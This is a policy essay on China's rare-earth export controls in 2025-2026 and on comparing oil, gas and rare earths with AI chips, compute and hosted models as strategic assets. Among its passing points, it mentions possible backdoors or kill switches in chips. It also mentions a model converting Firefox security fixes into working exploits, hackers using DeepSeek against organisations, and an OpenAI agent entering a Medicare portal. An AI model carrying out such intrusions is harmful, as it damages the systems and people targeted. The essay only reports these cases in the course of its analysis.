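On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) began requiring export licences for seven rare earths. MOFCOM's *Announcement No.18 of 2025* (2025) lists samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium, along with magnets that contain samarium, terbium or dysprosium. The rule took effect immediately and applied to all destinations.

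Officials had few licences ready, and in May China exported about three-quarters fewer rare-earth magnets than a year earlier. Ford closed a factory in Chicago for a week, and Suzuki stopped making one of its models in Japan.

The two governments were already using minerals and chips against each other. In December 2024 China had banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in retaliation for new American chip controls, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). Washington restricted sales of chip-design software to China in late May 2025 and lifted the restriction in early July, after China agreed to approve rare-earth licences. Later in July, Washington let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a less powerful AI chip made for China, and Commerce Secretary Lutnick linked the decision to the deal on magnets.

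### Pressure by buyer and by use

A ban cuts off every customer at once and pushes all of them to look for alternatives. With licences, officials can supply a German carmaker while delaying an American defence company, or approve three months' supply instead of a year's. They can also slow the paperwork without announcing it, which makes it hard for a buyer to tell pressure from bureaucracy. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, faced this problem in October 2026. He said some Chinese officials were helping and others were "quite bureaucratic", according to The Straits Times' *US raises concerns on China trade deal compliance*.

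China's actions against Japan in 2026 show how precisely it can aim its controls. In January it tightened controls on exports to Japan of dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) after Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said that a crisis over Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival. MOFCOM said the measure affected only military uses. Within days, Japan's Kyodo news agency reported that Chinese state-owned companies had told some Japanese buyers they would sign no new rare-earth contracts. Japan's imports of dysprosium raw materials fell by 82% in the first half of the year, according to a headline in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

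In October, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) said it was ready to keep easing rare-earth licences for European buyers and hoped Europe would help resolve licence cases involving Chinese organisations (Global Times' *China ready to continue facilitating review, approval of rare-earth export licenses* (2026)).

### Foreign-made goods with Chinese content

On 9 October 2025 MOFCOM added five rare earths to the seven it already controlled, leaving only four uncontrolled, according to Project Blue's *China's Ministry of Commerce announces enhanced export controls on rare earths*. (This count excludes promethium, which is radioactive and has almost no market.) MOFCOM also claimed authority over some goods made outside China, which Jones Day's *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* (2025) describes as a first for China.

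MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025) required a Chinese permit to ship certain foreign-made goods between two other countries if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value. The goods included magnets, parts that contain them, and the metal targets that chipmakers use to deposit thin films. Suppose an industrial motor has a 1-kilogram magnet that is 3% Chinese dysprosium. At an assumed price of $300 a kilogram, the 30 grams of dysprosium are worth $9, so the motor needs a permit unless it is worth more than:

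$9 / 0.001 = $9,000

American law has a similar rule for foreign goods with American content, but its usual threshold is 25%. The notice also covered goods that foreign companies made with Chinese rare-earth technology, much as American rules cover foreign chips made with American technology. Mayer Brown's *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025) points out the resemblance.

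| User or purpose | Treatment under the October 2025 notice |
|---|---|
| Foreign armed forces and military uses | Refused in principle |
| Companies on China's control lists, and subsidiaries they own 50% or more of | Refused in principle |
| Logic chips of 14 nanometres or smaller, and memory chips with 256 or more layers | Decided case by case |
| AI research with potential military uses | Decided case by case |
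| Medical emergencies and disaster relief | No permit, but notice within 10 working days |

MOFCOM would also have learned a great deal about China's customers from the permits. The rules required each seller to declare to the next what share of the product's value came from controlled Chinese rare earths. A German motor maker selling to a South Korean robot company would have needed to explain the sale to Beijing. Companies had already complained to the Financial Times in June that MOFCOM was asking licence applicants for production details and customer lists. Officials can use such records to work out which buyers have no other supplier, which is an example of the panopticon effect that Farrell and Newman described.

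### What each side suspended

MOFCOM presented the October controls partly as an answer to a US rule of 29 September that extended the Entity List's licence requirement to companies at least 50% owned by listed ones. Trump responded to the controls by threatening an extra 100% tariff on Chinese goods. He and President Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October and agreed on a truce.

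China suspended the October controls for a year, for all countries, along with its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. It also suspended its retaliatory tariffs and promised to buy American soybeans. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) says that the United States suspended the ownership rule and its port fees on Chinese ships for a year, and cut its tariffs by 10 percentage points. The United States also dropped the threatened 100% tariff, according to SCMP (2025).

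China gave up less than it seems from the list, because neither the 0.1% rule, due to start on 1 December, nor the controls on the five extra metals had taken effect when China suspended them. The American ownership rule had been in force since September, but the 100% tariff was only a threat. Both sides' concessions therefore included measures they had not yet imposed.

The two governments also gave different accounts of what they had agreed. The White House claimed that China would issue general licences for American customers and their suppliers, and that this amounted to the "de facto removal" of all China's mineral controls since 2023. Geopolitechs' *General License for Rare Earths and Critical Minerals* (2025) notes differences between this account and MOFCOM's statement. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News's *川習APEC峰會鋪路 中國延長暫停稀土等出口管制2個月* (2026) lists six suspended notices, which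 do not include the April licensing rule.

### After the Shenzhen meeting

On 9 November 2026, China extended the suspension of its October 2025 controls by only two months, a day before it would have lapsed. The United States extended 178 tariff exemptions and the pause on port fees to 9 January. Three days before China's extension, American officials had told China's vice-premier that China had to fulfil its promises on rare earths immediately. Greer had said in October that supplies were arriving, but more slowly and in smaller amounts than agreed. UDN's *陸鬆綁稀土輸美延長兩個月 鎵、鍺、銻及石墨等兩用物項至明年1月27日* (2026) repeats an unnamed think tank's estimate that China's rare-earth exports to the United States had fallen by 75% since Busan, but the estimate is too thinly sourced to rely on.

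Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, just after Washington announced its rule on renting compute to Chinese companies. China's commerce ministry said the rule broke understandings between the two leaders and threatened countermeasures. The meeting produced no new agreement on rare earths, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026). Five days later, China extended the pause on its gallium, germanium and antimony ban.

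| Chinese measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| April 2025 licences for seven rare earths | In force |
| October 2025 controls | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| December 2024 ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the United States | Suspended until 27 January 2027, but exporters still need ordinary licences |
| Ban on dual-use exports to the US military | In force |

The short extensions preserve the threat of renewed restrictions through the two presidents' next meeting, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that on 25 November Washington announced plans for a new 20% tariff on Chinese goods, and that MOFCOM reserved the right to respond.

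### What China gained and what it cost

China's 2025 restrictions won it much more than the events of 2010. Washington allowed sales of chip-design software to resume in return for rare-earth licences, and it suspended the ownership rule in the same deal in which China suspended its October controls. Bloomberg, in a report on the minerals ban published by The Straits Times, credits China's controls with helping to make Washington back down. American tariffs were also hurting American companies, so minerals were not the only reason.

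The restrictions did not stop Washington from issuing the rule on rented compute a year later. China had already extended the suspension of its October controls, and it did not reimpose them in response. Doing so would have ended the truce and given buyers another reason to find other suppliers. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at Natixis, argued that Chinese officials needed to hold off and negotiate with the friendlier parts of Trump's team, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

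Some buyers are already paying for alternatives to Chinese supply. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy a stake in MP Materials and guaranteed it a ten-year minimum price of $110 a kilogram for neodymium and praseodymium, nearly twice the market price at the time. The guarantee protects the company from the kind of price collapse that ruined Molycorp. In September 2026 USA Rare Earth completed a merger with the owner of a Brazilian mine that already produces dysprosium and terbium. Lynas agreed in October to buy the developer of another Brazilian deposit, but had not completed the purchase by early December.

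These projects have done little to weaken China's power so far. Its share of rare-earth mining fell from more than 90% in 2010 to about 60%, but its power comes from refining and magnet-making, and it kept most of both. China will lose more if the new owners build separation plants and magnet factories that survive the next fall in prices.

The Pentagon still depends on Chinese materials. Trump had ordered it to stop granting waivers for Chinese minerals from 1 January 2027, except in rare cases. On 4 December Interfax, citing Bloomberg, reported that officials had promised contractors waivers where necessary. The contractors had warned that without waivers they could not deliver the missiles and engines needed for the conflict with Iran.

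## Where comparisons with oil, gas and rare earths fail for AI

Whether a lesson from an older resource applies to AI depends partly on whether a supplier can take back what customers already use. China can refuse to sell a carmaker more magnets, but it can't remove the ones already in the cars. Anthropic, by contrast, withdrew its two newest models from every customer in one evening. Chips, the computing time they provide and the models that run on them also differ from each other, so each needs a separate comparison.

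| | Oil | Pipeline gas | Rare earths | AI chips | Hosted models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can a buyer store it? | Yes | Yes, underground | Easily | Yes, but not their computing time | No |
| Can another seller's product replace it? | Usually | Yes, if a pipeline connects them | Only the same metal | Often, after software changes | For many tasks |
| Can the seller withdraw it after delivery? | No | No | No | Not easily | Yes, within hours |
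| What makes it scarce? | Geology | Geology and pipelines | Processing plants | Factories | Chips, skill and secrecy |
| How long does it last? | Decades | Decades | Decades | Three to six years | As long as the seller runs it |
| Can a buyer copy it? | No | No | No | No | Only with the weights |
| Does a newer version do more? | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can it take harmful actions? | No | No | No | No | Yes |

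### Storage and ageing

Stored gas lets a buyer wait, and Ukraine's stores made it easier to refuse Gazprom's terms in 2009. A state cannot save up computing time before a crisis, because any hour a chip sits idle is lost. It can, however, keep chips and download open-weight models to run on them. Singtel expected little immediate harm from the November 2026 rule because it had already installed two-thirds of its system. Owning chips is therefore more like owning a small oil well than a full tank, since they keep producing without the seller but only at a limited rate.

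Chips lose value even when they sit unused in a warehouse. By the US government's measure of performance, about 440 of Nvidia's B200s match 1,000 H100s, which came out about two years earlier, so a government that had stockpiled 1,000 H100s would have wasted much of its money.

Chips also break, but so slowly that stopping deliveries weakens a buyer only gradually. Meta reported in 2024 that faults in chips or their memory had interrupted a 54-day training run on 16,384 H100s about 220 times. If every fault had destroyed a chip, the cluster would lose about 9% of its chips a year. The actual loss is lower because engineers can return many faulty chips to service.

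### Substitutes and withdrawal

States that control access to frontier AI are better placed than oil exporters to cut off a particular country. The Arab exporters could not isolate the Netherlands in 1973 because oil companies sent it other countries' oil. Chinese companies found a similar way around US chip controls by renting compute in Malaysia. But Arab governments had no practical way to follow each barrel, whereas the US government can make suppliers find out who uses a data centre. A developer can also refuse one customer and continue to serve others, if it can tell them apart.

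A substitute may also arrive too late. In 1988 Avtex, the only producer of a rayon fibre that American missiles and rockets needed, announced that it was closing. Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, recount that manufacturers could have certified other suppliers or adapted other fibres, but not before the rayon ran out. Officials negotiated a deal to keep Avtex open. A hospital that loses access to its AI model could face the same problem if it must test a new one before using it on patients, even if several good models are on sale.

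Customers of a hosted model receive nothing they can keep. Anthropic restored Fable 5 in July 2026 as easily as it had withdrawn it. This ease of restoration probably makes cut-offs more tempting, because a supplier can resume service as soon as it gets what it wants. A gas exporter, by contrast, has to restart a pipeline and may find that its customers have signed contracts with someone else.

Buyers possess their chips, but they may worry about hidden controls. Oil buyers have much less reason to fear that a supplier has tampered with what they buy. In July 2025 Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors in the H20, and Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors or kill switches. Ding and Dafoe call this kind of risk a "poisoned chalice", in which a supplier tampers with a component before the buyer receives it.

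### Factories instead of geology

Gretzinger's speculative essay *The Compute Bloc* contrasts oil, which is found in many regions, with advanced chips, which come from a supply chain that a few companies dominate. Chip buyers have fewer sellers to play off against each other, and they can't hope to discover a new natural source, as happened with oil in the North Sea.

People can build factories and invent substitutes for the materials those factories use. Before the First World War, Chile produced almost 80% of the world's nitrates, which armies needed for explosives. The British blockade cut Germany off from Chilean nitrates, but German companies had learned to make nitrogen compounds from air. Ding and Dafoe note that Germany might otherwise have lost the war much earlier.

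In peacetime, buyers can take a long time to escape dependence on a supplier. China still dominates rare earth refining more than fifteen years after its dispute with Japan. A seller whose power comes from factories may eventually lose that power, but a buyer negotiating next year cannot rely on that happening in time.

### Copies and a moving frontier

When oil companies sent extra Nigerian oil to Rotterdam in 1973, they left less for other buyers. A government can give its neighbour a copy of a model's weights and still keep its own. Computing capacity is more like oil, because a government can't use its chips while it is lending them. Allies could therefore share a model freely, but they would need rules like those of the International Energy Agency to share computing capacity.

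Copying also limits the developer's power. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that the Japanese company Rakuten built its largest model on one from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and that Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, uses Alibaba's Qwen. Neither Chinese company can take those weights back, though each can still withhold its next version.

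How much the next version of a model matters depends on the work. A tax office can keep using last year's model to sort letters, but a bank defending itself against hackers needs to keep up with the models the hackers use. This is why the June 2026 suspension threatened users of Mythos 5 more than ordinary customers. A supplier of frontier AI therefore has the most power over customers whose rivals also have it. Stored oil does not become outdated in this way, since a barrel from 1975 was just as useful in 1985.

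### Products that act

Unlike oil, which pollutes when it burns or spills, an AI model can search for weaknesses in a computer network. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 test in which GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, turned newly published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per attack. Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* reports that the security company CrowdStrike found that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries.

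Such risks give a controlling state a respectable reason to restrict supply, and foreign customers may struggle to tell whether a restriction is a precaution or a means of coercion. AI can also harm people who don't buy it. An oil importer can limit an exporter's power by buying less, but OpenAI's agent could still have entered the Medicare portal even if Australia had refused all of the company's products.

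The risk of misuse also complicates the search for secure supply. Nobody can withdraw a model's weights once they are published, so a buyer who relies on them can't be cut off, but neither can a hacker.

### What makes an asset strategic

Ding and Dafoe's theory helps to explain which parts of AI a government should worry about. They define how strategic an asset is as a product of three factors:

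strategic level = importance × externality × nationalisation

Importance is an asset's economic or military value. An externality is a benefit or harm to people other than the companies or military services making the decisions, which therefore invest too little or take too many risks. Nationalisation is how far that benefit or harm falls on one country and not on its rivals. Because the factors multiply, an asset that scores near zero on any of them is not strategic. Armies need machine guns, but most countries can easily make or buy them, so there is no externality for the government to correct. Basic scientific research benefits many people besides the researchers, but it scores low on nationalisation because rival countries can read the results too.

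Ding and Dafoe describe three "logics" by which the externality can arise. Under the cumulative logic, experience, scale or an early lead keeps competitors out, as with aircraft engines. Under the infrastructure logic, an asset improves many other industries or military activities, as railways did in the nineteenth century. The dependency logic covers essential goods with few suppliers and few substitutes, such as Chilean nitrates.

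They found that oil and chips each fit all three logics. The rows below on data centres and models apply the same definitions to the cases from 2025 and 2026.

| | Cumulative | Infrastructure | Dependency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Strong, because few companies have the money and experience | Strong, because better chips improve many industries | Strong, because few companies design or make the best ones |
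| Data centres | Moderate, because size helps but newcomers can enter | Moderate, because users abroad share the benefit | Depends on the operator and the supply of chips |
| Models | Uncertain, because training is expensive but competitors follow within months | Strong, if businesses learn to use them | Strong for frontier models, weak for routine work |

A country that hosts data centres keeps less of their benefit than their political prominence suggests. A Kenyan company can use a data centre in Finland, so much of the economic benefit crosses borders. The main benefit that stays in the host country is protection against a cut-off, which depends on who operates the site. Published model weights, like basic research, may be very valuable, but they give a country no advantage over others that can download them unless it has more chips or uses them better.

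Ding and Dafoe thought the infrastructure logic mattered most for AI and that dependency received too much attention. But they were writing mainly about great powers, and a state that imports nearly all its AI has more reason to fear a cut-off, as the June suspension showed. Their warning still applies to a government that spends its whole AI budget on data centres and has nothing left to help schools and companies use them.

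The logics can also conflict. Before the First World War, Winston Churchill had to decide whether the British navy should burn oil instead of coal. Oil gave ships more speed and range, but Britain had its own coal and would have to import oil from distant countries. A government that adopts the best foreign model similarly gains performance but comes to depend on a foreign supplier.

Suppliers face trade-offs too. Ding and Dafoe noted that American companies had about half the world market for chip-making equipment. Restricting those companies' sales to China would exploit China's dependence, but it could also shift revenue to European and Japanese competitors and help them catch up.

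Governments can also define a strategic asset too broadly. In 1986 the United States treated the whole machine-tool industry as strategic and negotiated limits on imports from Japan and elsewhere. Japan dominated only some types of machine tool, such as grinders for ceramics. New suppliers of other types were emerging in Belgium, Denmark, Italy and Spain, and the limits held them back. Governments pursuing "sovereign AI" risk the same mistake, since a country may need a few secure services much more than its own version of everything.

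### How far behind is the stockpile?

Open-weight models are the closest AI equivalent to an emergency stock. CAISI, a US government testing centre, downloaded a Chinese model and ran it on its own cloud servers without using Z.ai's service, according to its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). A foreign ministry with enough chips could do the same after a cut-off.

Several organisations have estimated how far open models trail the best closed ones. Epoch AI combines many tests into an index and also measures particular skills. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute run their own tests.

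| What the evaluators compared | Source | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Overall ability, January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months |
| Overall ability, GLM-5.2 in June 2026 | CAISI | About 6 months |
| Cyber ability, GLM-5.2 | AISI | 4 to 7 months |
| Cyber ability, GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI | 6 to 7 months |
| Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly, September 2026 | Epoch AI | About 7 months |

Epoch AI compares the four-month gap in ability to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

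Test scores may also overstate how well open models work in practice. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that closed models tend to be more robust and useful than open models with similar scores. Some of CAISI's results support this. On a public set of school mathematics problems, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 99.5%. On a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Mythos Preview 80.1%. Developers can't train a model on a test they have never seen, so the private result is probably a better guide to unfamiliar work.

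### The compute needed to run them

Some useful models need little hardware. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics chip matched the frontier of a year earlier or less. The largest open models need much more. Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to the investor Tunguz. If each takes one byte, the model fills 2,800 gigabytes of memory. Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes, so one copy needs at least:

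2,800 / 141 ≈ 20 chips

In practice an operator would probably use three eight-chip servers, or 24 chips, to leave room for users' requests. A university could afford that, but serving a country is another matter. Large models typically use only some of their weights for each token, which is a word or part of a word. Suppose a model uses 95 billion, as the name of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B indicates. Each weight takes about two operations, so a token takes 190 billion. An H200 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations a second, but chips spend much of their time moving data. If they achieve 5% of that speed, the 24 chips produce:

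24 × 1,979 trillion × 0.05 / 190 billion ≈ 12,500 tokens a second

At 50 tokens a second per person, 24 chips could serve 250 people at once. Serving 100,000 people at once would take 9,600 chips. These speeds are assumptions and could easily be off by several times, but even so, a state can store a model on a few disks but needs a large data centre to use it widely.

### If publication stops

Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so a country that uses them as insurance against US restrictions depends on the Chinese government's decisions. On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's catalogue of banned and restricted technology exports, which also covers rare-earth processing.

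Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) says developers would need a licence to export the weights of a model that has at least 2 trillion parameters (mostly weights), was trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, or ranks in the world's top ten in certain abilities. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) counts four Chinese models above the parameter threshold and none above the training threshold.

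The draft exempts technology that is already public, including open-weight models. It also mentions possible automatic approval for "open-sourced technologies", but the details are unsettled. Foreigners could use a restricted model over the internet without a licence, but running it on servers abroad would require one. For unpublished models, the draft would therefore require a licence only for access that China couldn't later withdraw.

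Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the rules as a proposal on 3 December, although exporters already have to register. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that Beijing wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them. A Straits Times column, *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), argues that Beijing is making clear that it can cut off the supply but is not doing so.

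Developers may also decide for their own reasons to stop releasing model weights. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba unveiled its latest flagship Qwen model without releasing the weights. According to Interconnects, Chinese open-weight developers are likely to be the first to run short of money.

If developers stopped publishing models altogether, existing copies would still work but would fall further behind the frontier. If the frontier kept moving at the same pace, a four-month lag would grow to 16 months after one year and 28 months after two. A government should therefore download each good model as it appears, which costs very little.

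### A cut-off with local chips for 30% of use

Suppose a country uses 100 units of AI work a day. Local chips can do 30 of them, and foreign data centres do the rest until every foreign supplier cuts the country off. Another country imports all its oil, 100 barrels a day, and has a 90-day stock when its imports stop. The table gives the average share of normal use that each country can then cover.

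| Length of cut-off | Oil stock | Local chips |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 100% | 30% |
| 90 days | 100% | 30% |
| 300 days | 30% | 30% |
| 2 years | 12% | 30% |

The oil importer can carry on as normal for three months, but unless it rations early, it then has no oil left. This gives it time to negotiate, but the exporter can work out when the oil will run out. The AI user loses 70% of its capacity on the first day, but its position then worsens only slowly as chips fail and models fall behind. Its supplier can do great damage in a week but gains less by holding out for a year.

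The country can also reserve its chips for the most valuable work. If the most important 30 units normally provide 60% of the total benefit, and an open-weight model does them 80% as well, the country keeps:

0.60 × 0.80 = 48% of the benefit

To do this, officials need legal power to move chips from private customers to hospitals or power grids, and a list of which services come first. They also need to know who operates the chips. If an American company runs half of them and obeys an order from Washington, only 15 units are left.

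If normal demand doubles from 100 units to 200, 30 units cover only 15% of it. But newer open-weight models may do more work on the same chips, as long as developers keep publishing them, while new inventions don't increase the amount of oil in storage.

### Where the older cases still apply

Some lessons from oil, gas and rare earths apply to AI because they don't depend on the properties that set it apart. G42 can't move its buildings in Abu Dhabi, so it risks hold-up, as the owners of mines and pipelines did. A new data centre needs chips from Taiwan, as a new rare-earth mine may need a Chinese refinery. A second AI supplier or a tested open-weight model can protect a country as gas storage protected Slovakia in 2009. Australia depended on OpenAI's logs much as gas buyers depended on Russian and Ukrainian meter readings.

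### The best case for comparing compute with oil

Economies and armies need a continuous supply of oil, and a few exporters sell much of it. The same is increasingly true of compute. A worldwide chip shortage would also raise prices for everyone, including Washington's closest allies, as the oil shortage did in 1973. Gretzinger argues that compute is more concentrated than oil ever was, and that this concentration will last longer because a new chip factory takes years, tens of billions of dollars and knowledge that few companies have. Compute should therefore give those who control it more power than oil gave its exporters.

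This argument is stronger on how much compute matters than on how its controllers can use it. Arab exporters could cut production and still earn more because the price rose so far, and they could sell the oil left in the ground later. A cloud company can't sell last month's idle computing time, and its chips age even when unused. The Economist points out that AI developers also need revenue to justify their investments, so they have reason to oppose a cut-off, at least when they have spare capacity.

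Gretzinger also argues that states negotiated rules for earlier resources because many states held a share of them, and that the few who control compute may never need to negotiate. But the countries that founded the International Energy Agency were mainly importers, and they could hold and share oil stocks without the exporters' consent. Compute-dependent states can likewise share open-weight models without US consent.

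### Electricity, rockets and nuclear fuel

Electricity is a better comparison for computing time. Both are hard to store, have thousands of uses and come from expensive equipment that is worth little when idle. In May 2022 Russia stopped selling electricity to Finland, which had been getting about 10% of its supply from Russia. Finland managed with its own power stations and imports from Sweden. The comparison fails for models because they vary in quality and improve each year, while one unit of electricity is as good as another. A model can also serve customers on another continent, while electricity has to come by cable from somewhere nearby.

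Like frontier models, satellite launches are offered by few providers, and governments care about how they are used. In the 1970s the United States agreed to launch the French-German satellite Symphonie only if its owners did not use it commercially. This condition helped persuade European governments to build their own rocket, Ariane, which first flew in 1979. In March 2022 Russia refused to launch satellites for OneWeb, a company partly owned by the British government, unless Britain sold its stake. OneWeb moved to American and Indian rockets but did not get back the 36 satellites waiting at the launch site. Both cases fit the bargaining over AI well, except that customers need continuing access to a hosted model but need a rocket only until their satellite is in orbit.

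Nuclear fuel is probably the closest comparison for the controls on chips. Uranium ore is fairly widespread, but few countries enrich it. Supplier governments license exports, inspect buyers and keep some control over how they use the fuel. In 2009 the UAE promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess used fuel in return for American nuclear cooperation, much as the Emirati AI company G42 later cut its Chinese ties to obtain chips.

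Long-term supply agreements have also failed. In 1963 the United States agreed to supply fuel for India's Tarapur power station for 30 years. India tested a nuclear device in 1974, Congress tightened the export law in 1978, and France took over the supply in the 1980s. The reactors could run for a while on the fuel they already had, as a data centre can run on its installed chips.

The International Atomic Energy Agency owns a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, enough to fill one large reactor, for countries that lose their supply for political reasons. Governments could set up a similar reserve for AI, but it would need new model weights every few months and chips that someone pays to keep available.
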